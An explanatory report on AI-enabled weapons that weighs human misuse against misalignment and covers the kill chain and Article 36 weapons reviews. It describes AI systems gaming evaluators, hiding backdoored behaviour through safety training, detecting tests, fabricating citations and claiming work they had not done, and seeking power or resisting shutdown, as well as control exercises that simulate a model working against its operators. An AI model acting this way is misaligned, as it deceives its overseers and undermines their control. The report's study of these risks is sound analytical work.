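# AI-enabled weapons: whether the danger lies in human choices or in misaligned systems

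## Misalignment, misuse and the decision to use force

AI-enabled weapons are weapons and supporting software that use artificial intelligence to help find, choose or strike a target. The term is loose, covering both a drone that steers itself onto a vehicle after losing its radio link and a program that searches satellite pictures for signs of troops. Much of this software now learns from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote, which makes it more capable but harder to check.

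People who worry about AI-enabled weapons disagree about where the danger comes from. Some hold the human-choice account, that AI risk depends mainly on what people decide to build, buy and use, above all for war. Others hold the misalignment account, that the core danger is AI systems pursuing goals no one intended, and that war makes this danger worse. The disagreement is partly substantive and partly a result of the two sides using words differently.

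### Two meanings of alignment

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it pursues the objective that people intended for it, whether or not that objective is good. A drone that hits exactly the car its operator described is aligned, regardless of who is in the car. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term in the same sense.

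In the wide sense, a system is aligned only if its effects are good for society, so the same drone does not count as aligned if the car held a family.

The US defence department, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, uses a definition that matches neither. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether generative models represent "human preferences or values" in what they do and produce. The entry does not specify whether those preferences are the operator's, the commander's or the public's. Under a literal reading, a targeting model could find every target its operators sent it to find and still count as misaligned if the people whose values count objected to the targets. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. As CNAS point out,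 it does not define the word, so it is unclear whether the department was accepting disobedient systems or harmful ones. Below, "alignment" on its own has the narrow sense.

Even the narrow sense of misalignment is ambiguous, because it refers to "designers or users", and the company that trains a model and the army that buys it may want different things. A model that refuses an officer's order because its developer trained it to refuse is aligned with the developer but misaligned with the officer.

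### Error, misalignment, misuse and structural risk

Weapons systems can fail through ordinary error without any AI. In 1991 a timing fault in the software of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, caused it to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The software made a calculation error and was not pursuing a rival objective. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Decades of testing and verification followed such incidents, and CNAS judges this effort reasonably effective for conventional software, whose rules an engineer can trace line by line. Neural networks, the learned programs behind most current AI, can't be traced this way because their behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numbers adjusted during training.

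A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the intended one. In the standard laboratory example, researchers trained an agent to run an obstacle course and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which in training had looked exactly like getting the coin. A system can also learn to score well without doing the task. In another experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rated how well it grasped objects. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

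In a military setting, engineers might train a network to find rocket launchers using pictures in which every launcher has a fuel truck beside it. The network may learn to find fuel trucks instead. It would still pass its tests, because the test pictures also show trucks and launchers together, but it would mistake a fuel truck at a petrol station for a launcher. A better camera and a larger model would help a system that was merely poor at spotting launchers, but they would only help this one find more trucks. CNAS treat this as the main practical difference between misalignment and unreliability, and add that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound because they are all in the same direction. A further worry is that the most capable language models may recognise the gap between their objective and the intended one and conceal it.

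The line between misalignment and ordinary error is not sharp, and many defence engineers would simply call the truck-finder a bad classifier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tries to distinguish the two by what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while a mistaken one does not know what its output will do. But the paper's notion of knowing is broad enough to include an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, so the truck-finder could still count as either. One wrong output proves little. To show misalignment, an investigator needs a pattern of failures in one direction, or evidence from the training.

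Misuse is harm that people cause with a system that works as they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the user supplies the harmful objective and the system's assistance changes what that user can accomplish. The size of the change depends on the user's ability, the model's ability and their combined outside access. A commander who uses accurate targeting software to locate the people of a village in order to kill them is misusing it, and its accuracy makes the harm worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that large-scale misuse even presupposes a fair degree of alignment, because nobody can carry out a plan with a system that will not follow it.

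The vocabulary of AI safety developed around civilian products, and its concept of misuse fits war badly. Shah and colleagues count an act as misuse only if the user goes against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker attacking critical infrastructure, and much of their remedy is to keep such people away from dangerous capabilities. If a defence ministry orders a targeting system and uses it as the contractor intended, that is not misuse under this definition, however many civilians die. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but not what armies do with AI in combat.

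The broader definition used here covers the ministry and its contractor, but whether they did wrong is a separate question. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, permits some killing and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Calling a strike misuse is a judgement about the strike, which cannot be made by inspecting the software.

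Structural risk is harm that grows out of competition and incentives without any single actor intending it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the railways of 1914. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, which helped to spread a war that few of them wanted. Historians still argue over how much this mattered, but the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could create a similar risk by weakening nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If software can track submarines and missile launchers from sensor data, a government may fear losing its weapons before it can use them. That fear gives it a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and war could follow even if no autonomous weapons were involved.

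Real events can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk categories overlap and don't cover every risk. As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself.

### Where AI enters the kill chain

The kill chain is the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly divide it into six steps.

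1. **Find.** Analysts search for possible targets in satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted messages. AI is well established here, because there is far more material than people can look at. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and even social media posts. Image models pick out vehicles and structures, while language software combs the text for hostile actors and their locations.

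2. **Fix.** Someone establishes exactly where the target is and what it is. Software can fuse several sources, say a radar return, a phone call and a photograph, into one entry on a map. Mistakes of identity enter at this step, and a strike can have perfect coordinates for the wrong thing.

3. **Track.** The force keeps the target in view as it moves. Image models can follow an object from frame to frame in a live feed.

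4. **Target.** Someone decides whether to attack, with what and when, and weighs the likely harm to civilians. AI can nominate targets and rank the options. CDAO have launched a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) with the US Indo-Pacific Command, and plan to deploy the first "targeting agents" within a year of the launch.

5. **Engage.** The weapon strikes. On-board software may guide it over the last stretch after the operator loses contact, run the whole engagement, or coordinate a swarm.

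6. **Assess.** Analysts judge what the strike did and whether to repeat it. Image models that register changes in buildings and terrain suit this work, and language models can draft the report.

Much of the AI therefore operates before anyone fires, and the person at the fourth step decides from a picture that software at the first three has already put together. If the map shows a launcher, the officer argues about whether to hit it, perhaps without anyone asking whether it really is a launcher.

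### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system gathers, ranks or proposes information or targets while a person formally decides. Armies have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, at first in the form of elaborate decision trees. Wood and colleagues urge writers to specify whether a system's role is advisory, recommendatory or executory. A map with vehicles marked on it advises, a list that puts one vehicle at the top recommends, and a munition that dives on the vehicle executes. (Whether software that never fires anything can count as a weapon in law is a separate matter.)

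The same image model can be part of a decision-support system, where its output goes to a screen and an officer chooses, or part of an autonomous weapon, where it is connected to the trigger. A drone may even change category in flight. If jamming cuts the radio link after the operator has picked a target, the on-board software is only steering. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon if the software then picks another target itself.

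Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both leave room for human decisions, but at different moments. With an autonomous weapon, people decide whether to switch it on, over what area, for how long and against what class of object. With decision support, a person formally decides on every strike. How much that decision means depends on automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. An officer who approves whatever the system lists first has made a formal decision but exercised little judgment. Critics cited by Wood and colleagues fear that such systems will lead to civilian deaths and weaken people's control over force.

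An often neglected argument against letting officers overrule the software is that if it is better than a tired officer at telling a launcher from a fuel truck, an officer who keeps overruling it will kill more people by mistake. But it is hard to know whether the software is better in a particular place and time, against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

US policy does not settle how much human control is enough. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January strategy did not explicitly rescind the long-standing preference for "meaningful human control", and warned that commanders might interpret the phrase differently or ignore it.

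### Two questions for comparing the cases

Two questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a bombed school and a hacked company. The alignment question is whether a system that did exactly what its operators intended would have prevented the harm. The decision question is whether a different human decision to build, buy or use the system would have prevented it. Both questions are this report's own, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point when they wrote that every way of looking at AI risk carries an implicit counterfactual, in which a particular person or thing is different.

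Harm might be prevented by a system that does what its operators intend, by a different human decision, by both or by neither. A Patriot battery that worked as its crew intended would have engaged the Scud over Dhahran, but a decision not to field the battery would not have stopped the missile. In the case of the murderous commander, the system obeys perfectly and the villagers die, so only a different decision would save them. The petrol station would have been spared either if the truck-finder had actually been detecting launchers or if an officer had refused to use it over terrain where nobody had tested it.

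Structural risk can arise without a misaligned system, and one government may be unable to remove it by choosing differently. Submarine-tracking software, for example, can work as intended, and one government's refusal to build it may not reassure rivals who cannot verify the refusal. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage from their speed. Every government can reason this way, so reducing the risk would take a joint decision by several governments.

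Whether an AI system is misaligned depends on what "intended" means. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a building, believing it is an arms depot, but it has been a clinic for a year. The officer intended to hit that building and also intended to hit an arms depot. A system that carries out the order destroys the clinic, while one that served the order's purpose would have raised the doubt first. The system that destroys the clinic is misaligned only if "intended" refers to the purpose of the order rather than its literal content. Anyone who judges whether a system is misaligned should say which reading they are using.

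It is easy to conclude that a better system or a better decision would have prevented a harm, because almost any harm disappears if one imagines flawless software or a world in which nobody built the weapon. A better system counts only if engineers could plausibly have made it, and a better decision only if an identifiable person or body could have taken it with what they knew at the time.

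## The two arguments about where the danger lies

According to both the human-choice account and the misalignment account, AI in war will kill people who should not have died. The accounts differ on how to prevent these deaths, and so on whether to focus money and attention on the people who order and buy these systems or on the systems themselves.

### The human-choice argument

Few of its holders set the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

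1. An aligned system does what the people who control it want.
2. In war those people want to find and kill others, and some of them will order or tolerate killing that the law forbids.
3. Better alignment does nothing to prevent such killing and may make it easier.
4. A developer that builds refusals into its system can't prevent it either, because a government can compel the developer to remove them, or buy from someone else.
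5. The main danger therefore lies in what people decide to build, buy and use, and work on alignment misses it.

The first step is true by definition, and the historical record is enough to support the second. The weak point is the word "main" in the conclusion. The earlier steps show that alignment does not prevent one kind of harm, but ranking that harm above others also requires knowing how often systems fail to do what their controllers want.

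Salvaggio (2026) defends the fourth step in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*. Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, was writing in March, days after the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The US government had threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Salvaggio argues that if a democracy can seize the property of a company that objects, nobody should rely on companies to make AI ethical or safe.

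He uses "alignment" in the wide sense. In the narrow sense, a Claude model without Anthropic's limits would be better aligned with the Pentagon, so the threat is evidence about who gets to choose a system's objective, not about whether the system then pursues it.

Salvaggio also argues that a language model can serve a war without firing anything, because it can make violence feel reasonable to the officers who plan it and to the public that reads about it. He draws on George Orwell's observation that officials called the bombing of villages "pacification" so that nobody would have to picture it. When Salvaggio asked one model to describe, without euphemism, what a bomb does to children at school, the system removed its answer as a violation of usage policies. He thinks a model that avoided this role would need to be trained on texts chosen for their conscience instead of general news and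 commercial writing, and would have to make its users uncomfortable. He considers such a product almost completely implausible.

The psychological claim may well be right, but its support comes from essays on film, propaganda and political language. Researchers could test it by showing officers the same proposed strike once as raw footage and once as a model's summary, and comparing how often they approve it. If officers approved the strike more often after reading the summary, the only remedy would be to keep the model away from that task. Making the model more obedient would not help, because it would already be doing what its users asked.

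Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute in the United States, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of AI safety has displaced an older discipline also called safety. They trace that discipline to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised ways of deciding how much risk the public should bear from nuclear power. In Starr's division of work, engineers estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and how many, and society, through its representatives and regulators, sets the risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. He considered it a mark of autocracy for technical experts to set that threshold themselves. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life.

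Once there is a threshold, engineers have to show that a particular system in a particular setting stays below it. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest of its four levels, a function may fail in 1 to 10 per cent of cases, and at the highest, in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. In a thousand cases, that means 10 to 100 failures at the lowest level and most likely none at the highest.

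Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in how AI companies evaluate their models. Alignment tests check whether a model has the right aims, and capability tests measure what it could do in the wrong hands. Neither measures how likely a targeting system is to pick out the wrong vehicle in a given city. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and do not certify vehicles in general. AI companies have also adopted the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. The companies may use the term for a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", with no number attached.

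The Pentagon has made the same shift. Its Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, but it tested capabilities instead of using the traditional methods, and a new unit for rapid experimentation then replaced it. Khlaaf and Myers West call the whole shift "safety revisionism" and conclude that it leaves the people who build the technology to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

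This supports the human-choice account in one respect, because someone has to choose the threshold however much the model improves. But Khlaaf and Myers West worry mostly about systems that work badly, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that aligned systems will work well for a murderous commander.

Failure rates measured in testing also may not hold in use. The truck-finder would meet any threshold on its own test pictures. To know whether its failure rate will hold at the petrol station, engineers have to find out what the network learned, which is a problem alignment researchers study. The fear that models will undermine their safeguards is also harder to dismiss as speculation than it was in 2025. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which frontier models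 broke through the limits on them and acted against real systems.

*When Peace Becomes an Externality* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, places the crucial decision earlier, in research itself. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. The paper argues that AI safety and AI ethics both treat peace this way, leaving it to those who later apply the research or make policy about it. By then, the work that feeds military and surveillance systems already exists, and peace initiatives have little influence over where research goes next. It proposes making peace a constraint on design and governance from the start.

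The diagnosis fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose chapters on malicious use leave out combat. It is harder to see how the remedy would work, because a model that recognises vehicles from the air is useful to both traffic planners and artillery units. At the research stage, there may be no way to prevent the military use without also preventing the civilian one.

### The misalignment argument

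The rival argument can also be put in five steps:

1. Training can leave a system with an objective other than the intended one, and tests may not reveal it.
2. Making such a system more capable can make its behaviour worse.
3. War brings out hidden differences between the two objectives and raises the cost of each.
4. Armies will still give capable systems more data, access and authority, because they gain an advantage by doing so.
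5. The core danger is therefore systems that pursue the wrong thing, and well-meaning commanders are not enough to avert it.

CNAS argues for the first four steps but does not quite reach the fifth. It wants the United States to have AI it can rely on in a contest with China, and it expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use.

In their view, misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability in three ways. Greater capability can make it worse and tests can miss it, as with the truck-finder. Its errors also compound. A mediocre logistics program wastes some fuel, whereas a misaligned one keeps pursuing the wrong goal until the supply line has a systematic weakness, and it may resist correction.

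The claim about tests has the best evidence. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input. The models passed standard safety tests and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, the experiment is weak evidence of how often training produces such faults by accident. Models also increasingly recognise that they are in a test. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test over 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

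CNAS partly blamed a change in training. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing a task. This makes any behavior that earns the reward more likely, including undetected cheating. In conversations typical of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up citations or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user.

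These models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were more capable than their predecessors but misbehaved less, so misalignment does not necessarily grow with capability. CNAS also accepts that models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in deployment, and that critics have reasonably called some of the experiments unrealistic.

There are several reasons to expect misalignment to cause more trouble in war. A hidden objective is most likely to affect a model's behaviour in situations unlike those in training, and combat keeps producing such situations, partly because the enemy is trying to create them. Developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armies need them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force. Training a model to deceive only with authorisation is harder than training it never to deceive.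 CNAS adds that models learn from text that includes many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence how models behave.

CNAS concedes that researchers have done little to find out whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave, so the third step is still an inference. The fourth is better supported, because a system that analyses intelligence well is more useful with access to more of it, and one that plans well is more useful with a direct line to command systems. CNAS therefore recommends exercises in which a team of people plays a model that is working against its operators. The team has the same access to email and code that the model would have, and tries to do harm without getting caught. CNAS also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another.

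### Whether alignment trades one catastrophe for another

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept a version of both arguments and find that the two are in tension. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that surpasses people in almost every kind of intellectual work. They think a milder form of the problem may already exist.

Aligning an AGI lowers the risk that it will take over but raises the risk that people will use it to do so. Whatever goal a misaligned AGI has, gaining power and resources and preventing people from switching it off will probably help it achieve that goal, so it has a reason to overpower humanity if it can. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, which gives them the means to subjugate everyone else if they want to.

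Critics dispute the argument's claim about power-seeking. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that extreme power would help with many open-ended goals, such as maximising something with no limit of time or place, and that the downsides would be small for a vastly superior system. Another objection is that a trained system may have only a collection of habits and no overall goal to maximise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that habits survive training because they are useful, and that seeking power might be one of them. They consider the argument credible but not established.

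Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the link between alignment and misuse depends on whose goals the system shares, so it is not a matter of definition. A system that shares the goals of a company's board or a general staff leaves everybody else exposed to misuse, but one that shares the goals of every being whose interests count could not be misused against anyone.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a plan of conquest. Or it might share its operators' current goals without adopting new ones when those goals change. That would hinder a dictator's long campaign, but it might soon leave the system misaligned. So the tradeoff isn't necessary in principle, and whether it holds in practice depends on engineers' methods.

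These solutions have limited use for weapons. Enemy soldiers have interests that count, but a missile's goals can't match those of the person it is about to hit. The nearest substitute for shared goals may be rules that both sides accepted before the war, such as humanitarian law. Orders change, so an army will also want a system that keeps up with its goals.

Several of the most common alignment methods seem to make misuse easier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human feedback with a model's judgements, based on a written list of principles. Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but the same methods can train a model on any preferences or principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges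 that its method makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. Even helpfulness and honesty can do harm, because a model that has both but is not reliably harmless will give a would-be poisoner accurate instructions.

In representation engineering, engineers find the activity inside a neural network that corresponds to a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken it as they choose. An AI designed to be corrigible lets people correct its objectives, but it also lets them give it worse ones.

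The damage someone can do with these methods depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it. Retraining it requires access to a fine-tuning service, and altering its internal activity requires having the model itself. A defence ministry that owns its system, or can pressure the company that does, has all three kinds of access.

Governments already use such methods for their own ends. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects cases of censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship is very different from killing, but a state that can train a model to refuse questions about the Party can presumably also train it to accept orders that its developer had ruled out.

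Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want more work on methods that make an AI safer without making it easier to steer, though they don't conclude that alignment research should stop. Candidates include robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs, and AI control, which limits and monitors a system on the assumption that it may be misaligned. They also want safety evaluations to cover misuse by a system's own designers and by anyone who steals it, and technical papers on alignment to state how others might misuse the techniques they describe.

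They put more weight on governance than on any of this, because slowing races between companies or states, requiring independent risk assessments and making developers liable for harm would probably reduce both risks. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download is less clear-cut, because it keeps power from concentrating and helps outside safety researchers but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

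### One targeting system, two designs

An obedient system for nominating vehicles to attack would nominate whatever its commander describes, while a disobedient one would check each order against its developer's reading of humanitarian law and refuse any it classifies as unlawful.

An obedient system finds whatever target its commander wants to destroy, whether that is a convoy of refugees or a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. A disobedient system may refuse to target the convoy, but it may also wrongly overrule the commander about the launcher because the launcher is parked next to something that looks like a clinic, and people in the town then die.

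Which design does less harm depends on how often each of these things happens. Let *p* be the share of orders that are unlawful, *r* the share of unlawful orders that the disobedient system refuses, and *f* the share of lawful orders that it refuses by mistake. Let *H* be the harm done by an unlawful strike and *L* the harm done by refusing a lawful one. The disobedient design does less harm on average when

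*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

Suppose that one order in a hundred is unlawful, and that the system refuses 80 per cent of the unlawful orders and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. The two sides are equal when *L*, the harm from refusing a lawful order, is about a sixth of *H*, the harm from carrying out an unlawful one. If a wrongly refused strike does more harm than that, the obedient design is better. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on *p*, the share of orders that are unlawful, which is a fact about the army and not the software. Refusals mostly block lawful orders in an army that almost never gives unlawful ones, but if an army gives unlawful orders every day, even a system that makes many mistakes saves lives by refusing.

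The formula leaves out that a government facing repeated refusals can tell its engineers to train them away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite such behaviour. If the government did this, *r* would fall to zero in the army where it mattered most. A developer could try to build a system that resists retraining, but then nobody could correct it if it had misunderstood the law.

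### Whether one danger makes the other matter less

Defenders of the misalignment account reply that human misuse does not make misalignment less dangerous. A murderous general and a system with the wrong objective can both exist, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. If alignment turns out to be easy, the main worry will be what people want from AI, but if it turns out to be hard, good intentions will not make AI safe. The two dangers may also overlap in the largest harms, because an AI powerful enough to help someone kill most of humanity would probably be dangerous on its own.

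This is a good answer to anyone who says that alignment doesn't matter, but it doesn't refute the human-choice account. Someone can accept that both dangers are real and object that the total danger is therefore greater. An aligned weapon still harms the people it is used against, which undercuts the common defense of AI development as a gamble in which everyone benefits if alignment succeeds.

Those who locate the danger in human choices reply that people also choose to deploy unaligned systems, so the deaths at the petrol station resulted from a purchasing decision. The Pentagon's January strategy put speed ahead of alignment, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the president directed it in a June 2026 memorandum to bring in frontier models faster. Developers make choices too, and CNAS observes that a company fighting for market share finds it hard to justify moving scarce staff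 and computing power from competitive work to alignment research.

In a sense, people did choose to use the flawed system, but the same is true of almost any technical failure. Someone decided to fly every aircraft that crashed, and investigators still look for what broke. Blaming the human choice is most convincing when the buyer knew about the flaw or had announced in advance that flaws were acceptable. It is least convincing when the system passed every test that anyone knew how to run, because the decision-maker then had no evidence of the flaw. Better tests would have changed the decision, and designing them is part of alignment research.

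### What national security practitioners rank highest

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 people in the field (Tkeshelashvili et al.), 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government or still did. When they ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51 per cent. Security holes in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI each got 39 per cent.

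The top answer is about what adversaries might do, so it supports the human-choice account less than it seems to. A respondent could rank it first without worrying about how the United States uses AI, while people like Salvaggio worry mainly about their own side.

When asked about military uses, 62 per cent of respondents ranked AI speeding up operations beyond human commanders' capacity to control them among their top three risks. This risk had the highest average ranking, ahead of autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation. It fits neither account neatly, because commanders could lose control of the pace even if they all meant well and every system did as its operators intended. That makes it closer to a structural risk.

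The respondents took loss of control seriously as well. Their median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. In written comments, a smaller group said misalignment and loss of control were underrated. Those who answered the nuclear weapons questions worried most about mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations and about people trusting them too readily under time pressure.

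The sample was not representative. The institute recruited through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, so it probably reached too many people who already cared about AI risk, and all of them were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The timing may matter more than any of this, because the survey closed days before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

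## When software counts as a weapon

If the danger of military AI lies in what people choose to build and buy, it matters whether software counts as a weapon, because governments put weapons through legal checks that they don't apply to other software. Under international law, whether something is a weapon depends mainly on what an armed force expects to do with it. Being made by people and useful to an army is not enough, since that is also true of boots and weather forecasts. The law also covers some equipment that isn't a weapon.

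### Article 36 and its terms

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not define these three terms, so lawyers have had to work out their meaning from what states do.

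Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a weapon is an instrument that can be used to conduct attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Many states also review weapon systems, which include any part integral to the attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would review a missile's targeting sensor along with the missile. Buchan regards the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon because it runs without interruption from identifying an incoming rocket to launching the interceptor.

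A means of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack but is not itself a weapon. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons and means, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks. It doesn't include the tactics of a particular unit.

In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Lawand (2006) counts a weapon as new if a state is acquiring it for the first time, however old the design, or if its function has changed. Buchan would require a fresh review of software that used to defend a state's own networks and now pursues attackers into theirs, but not of a drone made lighter to save fuel.

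Reviewers first check whether any rule specifically bans the weapon, as with poison or blinding lasers. If none does, they apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target. They need to consider only normal or expected use because, as Lawand notes, almost any weapon can be misused. So a review would probably not stop the murderous commander, since accurate targeting software would pass unless the state itself expected to use it against villages.

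Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is reliable.

That works if the tests reveal the weakness, but a reviewer who looked only at test scores would approve the truck-finder. Buchan warns that a neural network's good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain it, and that a system that keeps learning may change after the review.

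### Who has to review, and what the United States does

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but observers know of fewer than 20 that review new weapons. The true number may be higher, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

According to a Chatham House paper, the United States signed the Protocol on 12 December 1977, the day it opened for signature. It has never ratified the Protocol, but it does review weapons, and had a formal procedure for this by 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Israel, which is also outside the treaty, reviews weapons too. The US government treats its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice even without a treaty.

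The ICRC disagrees in part, holding that a duty to review also follows from the promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law in the Geneva Conventions, to which the United States is a party. Buchan accepts this but thinks the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a check against humanitarian law before a weapon reaches the battlefield, whereas the Article 36 duty starts when a state first studies the weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds that state.

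In answers to a questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) described how its system works. There is no single review body. An authorised lawyer examines each weapon that the department intends to acquire and considers three questions:

1. Does the intended use of the weapon cause needless injury by design?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits?

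A Navy command that wants a weapon must send the lawyers a list of the weapon's parts, a description of how it works and how sailors will use it, and a comparison of its accuracy with that of similar weapons. The lawyers generally can't impose conditions on their own, but they can recommend training or rules of engagement.

The Pentagon's rules require reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of methods of warfare, although a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often look at any new method proposed for it. The rules also have no separate category for means of warfare, the category that matters most for software. The department has reissued some of the directives behind these rules, including the main one on acquisition, which *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists with a date of September 2020.

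### Three tests for a weapon

National definitions of a weapon differ. Of those Lawand collected, Belgium's covers things "designed to put out of combat persons and/or materiel". Australia's covers instruments "used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten", and explicitly includes targeting devices. Norway's covers means of warfare "particularly suited for use in combat". These definitions date from the early 2000s and were not written with machine learning in mind, but they correspond roughly to three tests: what a thing was designed for, how people use it, and what it can do.

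| | What it was designed for | How people use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Weapon | Weapon, if a force plans to fire it | Weapon |
| Civilian truck | Not a weapon | Weapon, if someone drives it into a crowd | Weapon, because it can kill |
| Drone autopilot | Depends on the drone it was written for | Part of a weapon, if it steers explosives to a target | Harmless alone, lethal in an armed drone |
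| Target-ranking program | Built to support attacks, not to injure | Means of warfare, if officers choose strikes from its list | Can't injure anyone itself, but can multiply strikes |
| General-purpose language model | Not a weapon | Depends on the task | Depends on the model and the tools connected to it |

Each test classifies the missile as a weapon, but the results differ for almost everything else. The capability test also counts the truck, kitchen knives and fertiliser as weapons, so it needs a threshold of severity to be useful. The design test excludes the truck but is hard to apply to the autopilot. A hobbyist may write code that holds a drone steady over a wheat field, and a soldier may load the same code, unchanged, onto a drone carrying a grenade.

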